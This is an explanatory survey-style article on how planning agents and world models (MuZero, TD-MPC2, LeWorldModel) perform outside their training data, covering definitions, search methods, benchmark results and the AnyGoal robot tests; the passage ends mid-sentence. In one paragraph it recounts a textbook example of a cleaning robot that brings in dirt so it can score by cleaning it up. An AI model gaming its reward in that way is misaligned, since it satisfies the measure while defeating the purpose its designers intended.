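# Model-based and utility-based methods for acting outside an AI system's training data

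## What it means to act outside the training data

An AI system learns from a finite set of examples, and people then use it in situations those examples do not cover. A delivery robot may enter a building that was not in its training runs, or a game program may meet a level designed after its training ended. Engineers can prepare for this in two broad ways. They can collect behaviour that worked and train the system to produce the same actions in similar circumstances. Or they can give it a way to predict how the world responds to actions and a measure of which outcomes are good, and have it compute an action when the new situation arises. Control engineers take the second approach, using known equations of motion. Machine learning replaces some or all of those equations with a predictor trained on data.

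Whether either approach works depends largely on what is new about the situation. "New" can describe several conditions, which people often fail to distinguish.

### Out of sample, out of distribution, outside the support

A training set is a sample from a probability distribution, called the training distribution. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard distinctions. A test case is out of sample if it comes from the training distribution but was not among the training examples. A program that reads handwritten postcodes handles out-of-sample cases every day, because today's envelopes were not in its training set but were written in the same town with the same pens.

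A test case is out of distribution if the distribution has changed since training. In December the same program receives many more envelopes addressed by children. Its training data included a few of these, so they are more common now but not wholly unfamiliar. This problem is tractable. If no kind of envelope is more than ten times as likely in December as it was in training, the average error in December is at most ten times the average error under the training distribution.

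That guarantee does not hold outside the support of the training distribution, which is the set of situations with non-zero probability under it. For example, the program learns nothing about postcodes in Devanagari from postcodes in Arabic numerals. Outside the support, the ratio between the test probability and the training probability is unbounded. Netanyahu and colleagues use the term "out-of-support" whenever some of the test cases fall outside the support. Nzoyem (2026), in *Out-of-Support Generalisation via Weight-Space Sequence Modelling*, uses it more strictly, for test and training sets that do not overlap at all.

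Leaving the support of the training data removes the reason to expect a good answer but doesn't guarantee a bad one, as Nzoyem's experiments show. A standard neural network learned a wave with a slight upward trend, y = cos(10x) + 0.5x, from one range of x. Its mean squared error was 0.00021 within that range and 2.3672 beyond it, where a predictor that got the trend right and ignored the wave would have scored about 0.5. But on a second task, with readings from air-quality sensors, the same kind of network had a lower error outside the support (0.2284) than inside it (0.3175).

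The support of the training data can also have gaps. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) describes networks whose training inputs were only ever 0 or 1. The networks predicted well at those two values, but their behaviour in between depended on the random seed. Adding a little noise to the training inputs, enough to fill the gap, made that behaviour much more predictable.

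A test that researchers label "out of distribution" may still contain many familiar cases. *Positional Attention* (2024) calculates this overlap for networks that process lists of numbers. With lists of two numbers and a test range twice as wide as the training range, up to 43.75% of the test lists could still lie inside the training region. With lists of eight numbers and a range ten times as wide, at most 0.34% could. The meaning of a good score on a "wider range" test therefore depends on the length of the lists and how much wider the range is.

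Any method that predicts beyond its training data must assume how the function continues there. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) points out that data identify a function only on their support, the region of inputs they cover, so predictions outside it need explicit extrapolation assumptions. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that errors shrink at a known rate beyond the training distribution, but only for holomorphic functions, which are so smooth that their values in one region determine their values elsewhere. Nzoyem's own method cut the error on the wave to 0.3502. It fits a short straight line to each slice of the training range, learns a rule for how the lines change from slice to slice, and continues that rule beyond the range. Nzoyem presents the method as free of explicit built-in assumptions, but this seems too generous because the rule is itself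 an assumption that happens to suit waves.

### What can change at test time

A system that acts can face situations that differ from its training in several ways. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reviews agents that must perform in new settings without further training in them. It separates changes to the starting state (which includes the layout), the dynamics (how the world responds to an action), what the agent observes, and the reward. For a self-driving car, these could be an unfamiliar city, an icy road, fog, and a destination it has never driven to.

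Researchers have studied some of these changes more than others. Of the 55 test environments in the survey, 42 vary the state, 29 the observations, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics. Only one varies the dynamics alone, and none varies the reward alone. Kirk and colleagues attribute this largely to convenience, because rearranging objects in a simulator is easier than building one with adjustable physics. As a result, "generalises to new environments" in this literature often meant generalising to new layouts or colours. Sometimes the change was even smaller. In Procgen, a set of arcade games from OpenAI, the usual protocol is to train on 200 generated levels and test on the full range of levels from the same generator, so the new levels are out of sample but come from the same distribution.

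Familiar quantities can also appear in new combinations or take values outside the range seen in training. Suppose a walking robot has trained with high friction under low gravity and with low friction under high gravity. High friction under high gravity is a new combination. Friction higher than anything in training is outside the range, which is usually a harder problem.

Netanyahu and colleagues found a way to turn some range problems into combination problems. In one of their examples, a robot arm learns to reach goals inside one box and must then reach goals in a neighbouring box. Their method represents each unfamiliar goal as a familiar goal plus a difference, choosing the familiar goal so that a similar difference already occurred between some pair of training goals. Both parts are then familiar, and only their pairing is new. The network turns each part into a list of numbers, multiplies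 matching entries and adds up the products. Netanyahu and colleagues prove a bound on the test error, provided that the true function has this multiply-and-add form and that training covered enough of the pairings.

*Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) makes a simpler assumption, that the dynamics and the reward are approximately linear functions of whatever varies between settings. It uses this approximation to generate artificial experience for settings near a single training setting. Kirk and colleagues doubt that any method can improve generalisation to every kind of change, because an assumption that helps with one kind may hurt with another.

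### Policies, models and utilities

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with acting for reward, describes an agent's behavior in terms of states, actions and policies. The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. An action is something the agent can do in that state. A policy is a rule that maps a situation to an action, or to probabilities over actions.

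The most direct way to get a policy is behaviour cloning, which trains a network to assign high probability to the actions in a set of demonstrations. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) lists the weaknesses of this method. The demonstrations have to cover a wide enough range of situations. The network learns from situations the demonstrator reached but acts in situations it reaches itself, so a small mistake can lead it to a situation the demonstrations cover poorly, where it makes a larger one. And nothing in the training objective pushes the network to do better than the demonstrator.

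A world model predicts what follows from an action in a given state. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *World Models* that reinforcement learning researchers often use the term for a predictor of the next state paired with a predictor of the reward, while others use it for general-purpose simulators of almost anything. For questions about unfamiliar situations, it is useful to separate predicting outcomes from scoring them, because one can fail while the other still works. A model-based method uses a world model, while a model-free method learns a policy, or estimates of future reward, directly from experience.

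A reward function scores single states or actions, and the agent tries to maximise its total reward over time, often discounting later rewards. A value function estimates that total from a given state onward. A chess program might receive a reward of 1 for a win and nothing before that, while its value function estimates the chance of winning from a position in the middle of the game. A utility function ranks whole outcomes. If the utility of an outcome is the sum of the rewards along the way, maximising expected utility is the same task as maximising expected total reward.

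The rule for choosing is to weight each possible outcome by its probability, add up, and take the action with the largest total:

EU(a) = Σ P(outcome | state, a) × U(outcome)

P comes from the world model and U from the utility function. Russell and Norvig (1995) define an ideal rational agent in nearly the same way in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their standard AI textbook. Their agent takes the action it expects to do best by its performance measure, given what it has perceived and what its designers built in. A rational action can still turn out badly. For example, it is rational for a pedestrian to cross an empty street, even if a door then falls off an airliner and kills them.

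The textbook also sorts agents into classes, which lecture notes from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, order from simple to complex. The simplest agent uses a table that lists an action for every sequence of perceptions. Russell and Norvig calculate that a table for chess would need about 35^100 entries, and add that an agent with such a table could not cope if its environment changed unexpectedly. A simple reflex agent replaces the table with rules of the form "if this condition, then that action". A model-based reflex agent also keeps track of parts of the world it cannot currently see, but it still picks actions by rule. A goal-based agent predicts the result of an action and checks whether it achieves the goal. A utility-based agent also considers how good each result would be and how probable it is, so it can weigh a likely modest result against an unlikely excellent one.

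A cloned policy is a reflex agent, however large its network, while an agent that plans is goal-based or utility-based. The term "model-based" can be confusing here because it has two meanings. In the textbook's classification, it describes an agent that has memory, but in reinforcement learning it usually describes one that uses predictions to plan or to train a policy.

### How a planner finds an action

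Planning means comparing the outcomes that a world model predicts for different actions. The usual scheme for robots is model predictive control (MPC). The agent observes the current state, searches for a good sequence of actions over a fixed number of steps (the horizon), carries out the first action or the first few, observes the resulting state, and searches again. Frequent replanning keeps the model's errors from piling up, since each new plan starts from a real observation rather than a prediction. *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) uses the unexecuted part of each plan as the starting guess for the next search.

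MPC leaves open how to search. With continuous actions, such as the torques on a robot's joints, nobody can try every sequence. A common answer is the cross-entropy method. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) gives it as a short loop:

1. Start with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution over action sequences, and draw a batch of sequences from it.
2. Run each sequence through the world model and score the predicted result, for instance by its squared distance from the goal.
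3. Keep the few best sequences, known as the elites.
4. Reset the mean and spread of the distribution to match the elites, and draw again.

After some rounds, the distribution has narrowed around sequences that score well. *LeWorldModel* (2026) draws 300 sequences a round, keeps 30 and runs 30 rounds, so the model evaluates 9,000 candidate plans for each search. The mean of the final distribution is the plan. Some tasks need far fewer candidates. In a navigation test in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026), one round of 120 was enough.

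The method can also handle discrete actions. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) applies it to LunarLander, a simulated landing task in which the agent fires one of its thrusters or none at each step. The planner keeps a table of action probabilities for each of the next 25 steps instead of a bell curve. It draws 384 sequences, keeps the 48 with the highest scores, and shifts the probabilities towards the actions in those 48. A sequence scores well if the model predicts high reward and a low chance that the episode will end. The planner does this for four rounds, so the model predicts 38,400 steps for each action the lander takes.

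An alternative to sampling is to follow the gradient, adjusting the actions in whichever direction the model predicts an improvement. According to *Manufacturing Differential Sparsity* (2026), researchers often prefer sampling for navigation and for handling objects because it performs better there. Sampling works less well as the number of action dimensions grows, because random draws cover less of the space.

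Tree search suits board games and other problems with a short list of moves. The current position is the root, each legal move is a branch, and the model supplies the position that each move leads to. The search then branches again from those positions. The tree grows very fast. With 35 moves per position, looking four moves ahead gives 1.5 million lines of play. Practical programs therefore search mainly the promising branches and stop long before the end of the game. A value function scores the positions where they stop, and the program passes those scores back up the tree to rank the moves at the root. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, does this inside a model that it has learned.

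### A corridor of ten cells

A small example shows where a planner's answer comes from. In a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 9, the demonstrations start in cells 0 to 4 and always step right until they reach the goal at cell 5. At test time, the agent starts in cell 4 and the goal is cell 2.

A cloned policy steps right because every example in its training data is labeled "right", and a policy that always outputs "right" fits them perfectly. Telling the network where the goal is wouldn't help by itself, because the goal was at cell 5 in every demonstration, so the data don't show how the action should depend on the goal's location.

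A planner might have the model "new position = position + step", where a step is +1 or −1, and the utility "minus the distance to the goal". A step right leads to cell 5, three cells from the goal, with utility −3. A step left leads to cell 3, with utility −1, so the planner steps left, and then left again. It would make the same choice on a slippery floor. If each step worked 80% of the time and otherwise left the planner in place, stepping left would have an expected utility of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−2) = −1.2, against −2.8 for stepping right.

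The planner appears to generalise where the policy could not because someone gave it a model that specifies the effect of a left step. No demonstration contains one. If the planner had to learn a slightly looser model from the demonstrations, "new position = position + b × step + c", it could not determine that effect. Every recorded step was +1 and moved the agent one cell to the right, so the data establish only that b + c = 1. Whoever wrote the model above chose b = 1 and c = 0, but b = 0 and c = 1 fits every demonstration just as well. With those values, the corridor is a conveyor belt that carries the agent right whatever it does. Both actions then lead to cell 5, and the planner cannot rank one above the other.

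The model only has to be accurate enough to rank the two actions correctly. From cell 4, it predicts that a left step leads to position 5 − 2b, and the planner chooses that step over a right step for any b between 0 and 3. A single recorded left step would be enough to determine b, as long as the linear form is right. The form fails at cell 0, where the model predicts that a left step leads to cell −1, which does not exist.

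The utility needs the same scrutiny. In this example, the designer wrote the utility and made the goal an input. If the agent had instead inferred it from the demonstrations, it could have arrived at either "minus the distance to cell 5" or "further right is better". These rank cells 0 to 5 identically and differ only on cells 6 to 9, which no demonstration visited. Both would send the agent to the right even if the goal moved to cell 2.

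Planning got the agent to the new goal only because the model correctly predicted the result of an action nobody had tried, and the utility function correctly valued outcomes nobody had reached. More demonstrations of the same kind would not have ensured either.

Russell and Norvig give an example in which only the utility is wrong. If a cleaning robot is scored by the amount of dirt it cleans up, a clever robot will bring in a load of dirt every morning and quickly clean it up again. Its predictions about dirt are accurate, but the score, which would work well enough for any robot that only cleaned, also rewards this robot for cleaning up dirt it brought in.

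## MuZero on game levels and robot tasks it never trained on

In the corridor example, a designer wrote the model and the utility function by hand. MuZero learns both from experience and then plans with them. That made it an obvious agent for testing whether planning helps in unfamiliar situations, and researchers ran several such tests between 2020 and 2023. The test scores are now mainly of historical interest, but in 2026 researchers were still working on the weaknesses the tests had revealed.

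### Three networks and a search rule

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes three networks that train together. The representation network turns recent observations, such as the last few screens of an Atari game, into a block of numbers called the hidden state. The dynamics network takes a hidden state and an action, and outputs a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The prediction network takes a hidden state and outputs a value estimate and probabilities over actions, called the policy prior.

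To plan, MuZero runs the representation network once on the current observation. It then works only with hidden states, applying the dynamics network to one imagined action after another. Each simulation adds one untried action to the search tree and updates the estimates along the path to it. MuZero ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 per search in Atari.

With so few simulations, the choice of which branch to follow matters a great deal. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, write out the rule. In slightly simplified symbols, the search follows the action with the highest

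Q(a) + c × P(a) × √(ΣN) / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average return the search has found after action a, P(a) is the policy prior's probability for it, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and ΣN is the total number of tries at that position. The factor c starts at 1.25 and rises very slowly.

Suppose the search has tried action A 24 times, with an average return of 0.50, and action B once, with a return of 0.55. The prior gives A 90% and B 10%. A scores 0.50 + 1.25 × 0.9 × 5/25 = 0.725 and B scores 0.55 + 1.25 × 0.1 × 5/2 = 0.8625, so the search tries B. If the average returns don't change, it tries B once more and then goes back to A, even though B still has the higher average. If the prior had given each action 50%, the search would have kept trying B until B had more tries than A. A low prior therefore limits how often the search tries an action, whatever return the model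 predicts for it.

When the search ends, MuZero picks a real action at random, with probabilities that depend on how often the search tried each one. Training then uses stored stretches of play. The networks start from a real observation, take in the actions that MuZero actually chose over the next five steps, and make their predictions at each step k. The loss adds up three errors per step, plus a penalty on large network weights:

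loss = Σₖ [ reward error + value error + policy error ] + λ‖θ‖²

The reward target is the reward MuZero received. The policy target is the share of tries that the search gave each action. The prior therefore learns to imitate the search, and the next search starts from a better prior. The value target is the final result for board games, and for Atari it is the discounted reward over the next n steps plus the search's value estimate at the end of those steps.

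On the games it trained on, MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero, which had the rules of chess, shogi and Go built in, and outscored the best earlier model-free agent in 42 of 57 Atari games.

### A model that predicts only what planning needs

MuZero's hidden states only have to support correct predictions of rewards, values and policies. They don't have to correspond to the true state of the game, and nothing in the loss requires the model to predict the next screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues call this idea value equivalence, meaning that a sequence of actions starting from the same real situation should earn the same total reward in the model as in the environment. Such a model can ignore a scrolling background that never affects the score.

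But a model is value equivalent only with respect to some set of policies. According to He and colleagues, planning is guaranteed to be optimal only if the model is right about every deterministic policy, including ones the agent has never followed. The conveyor-belt model of the corridor, for example, is value equivalent for a policy that always steps right, because it predicts that policy's rewards exactly, but it is useless for deciding whether to step left.

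### New levels from the same generator

In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021), Anand, Walker and colleagues tested MuZero on all 16 Procgen games at the "hard" setting. They used a version that reruns its search on stored experience to get fresher training targets. The agents trained on 10, 100, 500 or unlimited levels for 30 million frames, then played levels drawn from the full range. Anand and colleagues rescaled each game's score so that 0 is the benchmark's minimum and 1 its maximum, then averaged the scores across games.

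After training on 500 levels, MuZero scored 0.50 on new ones. The best earlier method, built specifically for this kind of generalisation, had scored 0.485 after 200 million frames, and PPO, a standard model-free algorithm, had scored 0.22. MuZero's scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.55 across random seeds, so it roughly tied with the best earlier method while using about a seventh as many frames.

To find out how much of this came from planning, Anand and colleagues built a version of MuZero without its model-based parts. It used Q-learning, which estimates the total reward that will follow each action and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. This version shared MuZero's code, network architecture and method of replaying experience, and it scored 0.36. They then gave it a five-step model like MuZero's but still had it act without planning, so the model could only affect what the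 network's internal representation captured. The score rose to 0.45.

Of the 14-point gap between Q-learning and MuZero, 9 points came from learning a model and 5 from planning with it. Those 5 points do not isolate the benefit of looking ahead on a new level, because Anand and colleagues also count using search to produce training targets as planning.

They also added three "self-supervised" losses, each of which gives the model something to predict besides rewards, values and policies:

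- The reconstruction loss trains the network to redraw future frames from its hidden states. It includes an extra penalty for the worst pixel, so that the network can't do well by drawing the background and leaving out a small enemy.
- The contrastive loss trains the network to match a predicted future state with the frame that really followed, among unrelated frames.
- The self-predictive loss trains the model to predict how the network itself will encode future frames, with no wrong answers to reject.

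With 500 training levels, these raised MuZero's score from 0.50 to 0.57, 0.63 and 0.64 respectively. The contrastive version matched plain MuZero's final score after only 10 million frames. Reconstruction also raised the score of the Q-learning replica with a model to 0.54, slightly above plain MuZero's, although the ranges across seeds overlapped.

Anand and colleagues trained a separate decoder to reconstruct images from MuZero's hidden states in the game Chaser. The decoder placed the player's character accurately at the current step but not five steps ahead. When MuZero was trained with the reconstruction loss, the decoder could do both. The character's position matters for the score, but training on rewards alone had not been enough for the model to keep track of it, which is a problem for the argument that a model need only predict what matters for reward.

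The average covers large differences between games. In Plunder, the contrastive loss raised the score on new levels from 0.17 to 0.94, but it also raised the score on training levels from 0.38 to 0.97, so plain MuZero had not learned the game. Jumper is a better example of improved generalisation, because the training score rose from 0.75 to 0.89 while the score on new levels rose from 0.32 to 0.78. In Dodgeball, the contrastive loss lowered the score on new levels from 0.77 to 0.29. Every agent scored below zero on new levels in Maze, where looking ahead might be expected to help most.

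The number of training levels mattered more than any of these additions:

| Training levels | MuZero on training levels | MuZero on new levels | With reconstruction, new levels | With contrastive loss, new levels | With self-predictive loss, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
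| Unlimited | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

Plain MuZero's score on its training levels barely changed, while its score on new levels rose almost tenfold. Self-supervision added at most 0.06 when the agent had trained on 10 levels and up to 0.18 when it had trained on 100. The results for 10 and 100 levels come from a single run each, so the small differences between the three losses in those rows mean little.

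As usual with Procgen, the test levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so none of these tests took MuZero outside its training distribution. The score of 0.07 shows that ten levels are a poor sample of what a level generator can produce. The tests didn't measure how MuZero would perform if the generator or the game's physics changed.

### New reward functions

Meta-World is a set of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as reaching for a point or pushing an object. Anand and colleagues used it to test the effect of changing the task itself, but in its easiest test, ML-1, only the goal position is new. MuZero succeeded every time on all three ML-1 tasks, and the Q-learning replica succeeded at least 97.5% of the time.

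The harder tests, ML-10 and ML-45, train an agent on 10 or 45 tasks and then evaluate it on tasks with new reward functions. MuZero trained from camera images for 50 million frames. After training on ML-45, it succeeded in 77.2% of attempts at the training tasks and 17.7% of attempts at the new ones, compared with 55.9% and 10.8% for the Q-learning replica. On ML-10, MuZero's success rate fell from 97.6% on the training tasks to 26.5% on the new ones, and the Q-learning replica's fell from 85.2% to 6.8%.

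MuZero did better than its Q-learning replica on both tests, but it still failed at most of the new tasks, and self-supervision no longer helped. Reconstruction made almost no difference to success on the first attempts at new tasks (18.5% on ML-45, 25.0% on ML-10). The contrastive and self-predictive losses, which had helped a lot on Procgen, lowered the ML-10 figure to 17.0% and 17.8%. After another 10 million steps of practice on the new tasks, MuZero reached 76.7% on ML-45 and Q-learning 78.1%, so MuZero no longer had an advantage in final success rate.

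MuZero's design makes a new reward function hard to handle because there is no separate place to enter one. The corridor planner took its goal as an input, but in MuZero reward is an output of the dynamics network, and the value estimates summarise rewards from the training tasks. Anand and colleagues did feed the agent its recent rewards, but these gave it only some evidence from which to infer the task.

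"Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models" suggests several causes for the weak transfer. The agent collected its data while pursuing the training tasks, so its model may be wrong about movements that only the new tasks require. Training on rewards may have led the network to represent features that mattered for the old tasks at the expense of others. The agent also has to discover what earns reward, and its memory of 15 frames may be too short for that. The experiments don't separate these explanations, so it is unclear how much of the failure came from the agent's predictions and how much from its evaluation of outcomes.

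### Where the model's predictions go wrong

He et al. tested a version of the first explanation in simpler settings, where they could compare MuZero's model with the real environment. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For a given state and sequence of actions, they calculated the value error, which is the difference between the total discounted reward the environment would give and the total the model predicted.

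This error grew with the number of steps even for the agent's own policy, which produced the training data. It was close to zero for short sequences but clearly larger by the tenth step in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, although the model had trained on ten-step sequences. So the model was not fully value equivalent even for the policy it should have represented best.

He and colleagues then ranked every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four in the other two games, by how likely the agent was to choose it. In all three games, the model's value error was larger for less likely sequences. The pattern seemed to become clearer with more training, possibly because the agent's behaviour became more predictable and so it collected less varied data.

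Random sequences may be a harsh test, since no sensible agent would choose many of them, so He and colleagues also tested how well a model saved early in training could evaluate the better policy that the same agent reached later. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, the early models made large errors. This limits what planning can achieve, because a deeper search won't find a better policy if the model underestimates its value. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where the comparison covered only five steps, which gave the policies less time to earn different rewards.

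To see how this affected decisions, He et al. ran the search with and without the policy prior, in either the learned model or the real environment. They removed the value network from the search so its estimates could not compensate for a poor model. Without the prior, search in the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the prior, it improved on the policy network in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than search in the real environment did. In Breakout, it never beat the policy network.

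The prior is usually described as a way to save time by directing the search to promising moves. Jinke He and colleagues found that it also directs the search to moves the model can predict. In Cart Pole, after 2,000 training steps, a search guided by the prior stayed closer to the agent's usual actions and had a smaller value error than one that treated all actions alike. This protects MuZero from its model's errors, but it also discourages the unusual actions that a new situation might require.

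These results apply to MuZero with its original loss. He and colleagues suggest that losses such as reconstruction may generalise better when data are scarce. Anand and colleagues' results only partly support this, because reconstruction helped much more with 100 levels than with 10. But those agents lacked different levels, not frames, and He and colleagues may have meant another kind of scarcity.

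### More search at test time

If the model is least reliable in unfamiliar situations, extra planning there may not help much. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2020) had already measured this on eight tasks, including Ms. Pacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a small board and three simulated control problems. They switched MuZero's search on and off at different stages and scored the results from 0 (an untrained policy) to 100 (full MuZero).

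An agent that looked only one step ahead to compute its training targets had a median score of 46.7. Using the full search to compute those targets raised the score to 68.5, using it only to choose actions during training raised it to 66.7, and doing both raised it to 90.3. Search at test time added only the remaining 9.7 points. In a separate comparison of fully trained agents, scores with and without search at test time differed by 7.4 points.

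Raising the agents' budget to 625 simulations, far more than usual, lowered their median score by 4.7 points. Scores rose slightly on Sokoban and on Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed arm, but fell on Minipacman, a simplified Pac-Man. Schrittwieser and colleagues had similarly found that extra search time kept improving MuZero at Go, but that the gains in Atari levelled off at around 100 simulations.

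The agents trained by He and colleagues gained more than this from planning, throughout training. They suggest that one reason for the difference may be that a well-trained policy network already chooses nearly the best action in a familiar game, leaving little for the search to add. Search should add more in a new environment, which Hamrick and colleagues also tested. They trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes, then tested them on new mazes from the same generator and on mazes from a different distribution. Unlike the Procgen experiments, the second test took MuZero out of distribution.

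In both cases, search in the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, but performance fell sharply beyond that. Replacing the model with the real simulator helped more, especially for agents that had trained on few mazes. But performance still levelled off well below that of an agent trained directly on the test mazes, and it began to fall at 3,125 simulations even with perfect predictions.

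If search with a perfect model does harm, something else must be wrong, and Hamrick and colleagues traced the problem to the value estimates and the policy prior. The clearest evidence comes from replacing MuZero's search with breadth-first search, which tries every action instead of following the prior. Performance fell sharply, even with the real simulator. Sokoban has five possible actions, so five steps of this search evaluate each action once and choose the one that scores highest. This did much worse than following the policy network without search. The value network had learned mostly from actions the policy favoured, and its errors on the others were large enough to make bad moves look good.

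Hamrick and colleagues acknowledge that a good model can't make up for value and policy networks that don't generalise to a new setting, and that it is unclear what the model is still needed for when those networks do generalise.

### Later work on search and value errors

*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the collapse reflects a problem with planners in general, not just with breadth-first search, which is an unusual choice. The paper compares two agents for simulated robot control. TD-MPC2 plans three steps ahead and uses a value function for everything after that. MR.Q learns a similar model, but only to improve its internal representation, and acts without searching. Adding TD-MPC2's search procedure to MR.Q made MR.Q worse on nearly every task, although the two agents' models were about equally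 accurate. On a task where a simulated humanoid has to stand up, search raised TD-MPC2's score by 234 points and lowered MR.Q's by 757, on a scale that runs to 1,000.

They blame a mismatch between the actions the agent takes and those its value function learns about. Search chooses the actions in the environment, but running a search for every training target would take far too much computation, so the value function learns to evaluate the choices of a separate policy network. Its estimates for unfamiliar actions are often too high, and because search picks the actions with the highest estimates, it tends to pick overestimated ones. Adding search to MR.Q increased overestimation in nearly every environment and improved performance only in the one where overestimation was lowest.

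To fix this, they train ten value functions and use the lowest estimate in both training and planning, so an action is rated highly only if all ten estimates are high. On a set of tasks for humanoids with hands, their agent, MRS.Q, scored 0.58, compared with 0.31 for MR.Q without search and 0.38 for MR.Q with ordinary search. On Gym, an older set of simulated walking and running tasks, MRS.Q scored 1.54, compared with 1.46 for MR.Q without search and 0.67 with ordinary search. But on the DeepMind Control Suite, MRS.Q scored 0.81, slightly below MR.Q's 0.84 without search. All of these are continuous control tasks, and each agent trained on the task it was tested on, so the results show a fault in planning but don't show that the fix helps in new environments.

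Chang and colleagues also show that a planner can fail even with a perfect model and a perfect value function. In a chain of states, for example, one of ten actions might lead forward at each step while the other nine lead to a dead end. A planner that draws 1,000 random action sequences would find a successful three-step path about 63% of the time, but a ten-step path only about once in ten million attempts. An agent that took the highest-value action at each step would always succeed.

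Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization*, address the same mismatch by restricting the search instead. They prove an upper bound on the error the mismatch can add to each value update, and this bound grows as the search's behaviour moves further from the behaviour that collected the data. Their planner refines random action sequences step by step, favouring those with high predicted returns, and scores actions higher when they resemble the stored data. He and colleagues found that MuZero's policy prior plays a similar role, but here the restriction is deliberate.

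It is less certain how much of the benefit comes from staying close to the data. In a test with 80 tasks, a very strong preference for familiar actions made the planner worse, because it mostly copied old behaviour. With the preference switched off, it still scored 75.29, against 57.1 for TD-MPC2, so the method of refining plans must account for a good part of the improvement. The gap also narrowed as the models grew, and Cheng and colleagues think this is because larger models predict more accurately. Model accuracy therefore still seems to matter, even if it isn't sufficient.

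Cheng and colleagues trained an agent on 70 tasks and then let it practise on each of 10 new ones for 40,000 steps. It learned the new tasks much faster than an agent starting from scratch, except for a hopping task, where it still performed poorly. The researchers attribute this to the agent's internal representations of the hopping task, which were very different from those of the training tasks.

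## Robot world models asked to reach new goals

Many newer world models for robots predict only what follows from an action, whereas MuZero's model has a goal built in. The user supplies the goal at test time, often as an image of the desired result, and the planner searches for actions whose predicted result is close to that goal. This works like the corridor planner, but with a learned model instead of a hand-written one, so in principle it should be able to pursue a new goal without retraining.

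Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, tested whether world models can help robots reach new goals. Their clearest example uses Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent moves around a flat surface and pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. LeWorldModel was trained on expert runs of this task, and a planner using it reached 85% of its goals when they came from more pushing. Success fell to 27% when the goals came from Avoid-T, a task in which the agent has to reach a corner without touching the block, even though the physics is the same and the agent also moves through empty space in the expert runs, on its way to the block.

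### Familiar parts in new combinations

The AnyGoal benchmark has eight such variants, built on four base tasks:

- In TwoRoom, an agent passes through a gap between two rooms. In the variant TR-Route, it follows a triangular route instead.
- Push-T has three variants. Besides Avoid-T, there is Stack-T, where the agent has to push the block onto the target facing the opposite way, and Anti-goal, where the block starts near the target and the agent has to push it away.
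- In Insert-Peg, a robot arm puts a peg into a slot. Avoid-Peg has the arm move around the slot without touching the peg, and Extract-Peg has it pull the peg out.
- In Cube, a gripper picks up a cube and moves it. In Cube-Hop, the gripper moves between points and leaves the cube alone. In Cube-Diagonal, it grips the cube by opposite edges instead of opposite faces.

TR-Route, Avoid-T, Avoid-Peg and Cube-Hop only involve moving through free space, while the other four depend on contact with an object.

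To check that no variant contained something the model had never seen, Nam and colleagues recorded 400 runs of each and compared them with the training data one factor at a time. For Push-T, the factors are the agent's position, the block's position, the block's angle and the action. A factor passed if nearly all of its values lay within the training range and at least 95% fell where training values were reasonably common. Every factor in every variant passed. Because they had chosen the goals to require rare combinations of factors, they then estimated how common the full combinations were. For example, the training data contain many steps to the left and many blocks on the right, but few steps to the left while the block is on the right.

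Each test starts at some point in a recorded run, and the goal is the state 25 steps later in the same run. In the goal state, the agent has moved and the block hasn't, but the planner gets no explicit instruction to avoid the block. An attempt succeeds only if the agent and the block both end up close to their goal positions.

The planner uses the cross-entropy method. In *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared four search methods and found that this one did best, so a poor choice of search method probably doesn't explain the failures. But the planner has 50 steps in total and carries out all 25 steps of a plan before it plans again, so it has only one chance to correct a mistake.

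### How a predictor can ignore the action

A model that learns from expert runs can predict the next state in two ways. It can learn how each action changes the state, or it can learn what the expert usually does in that state and predict the result of that. Nam and colleagues write the second prediction as

T^π(s′ | s) = ∫ T(s′ | s, a) π(a | s) da

Here T(s′ | s, a) is the true probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and π(a | s) is the probability that the expert takes action a in state s. The integral averages over the expert's actions, so the left-hand side doesn't depend on any particular action. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, a model that outputs T^π makes no errors on the training data, even though it ignores its action input.

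The conveyor-belt model of the corridor was an extreme case. In Push-T, an expert that is far from the block nearly always moves towards it. A model could therefore learn that the agent drifts towards the block whatever action it takes.

To look for this shortcut, Nam and colleagues took states from the training data, replaced the recorded action a with each of nine alternatives a′, and measured how much the network's internal representation φ of the result changed:

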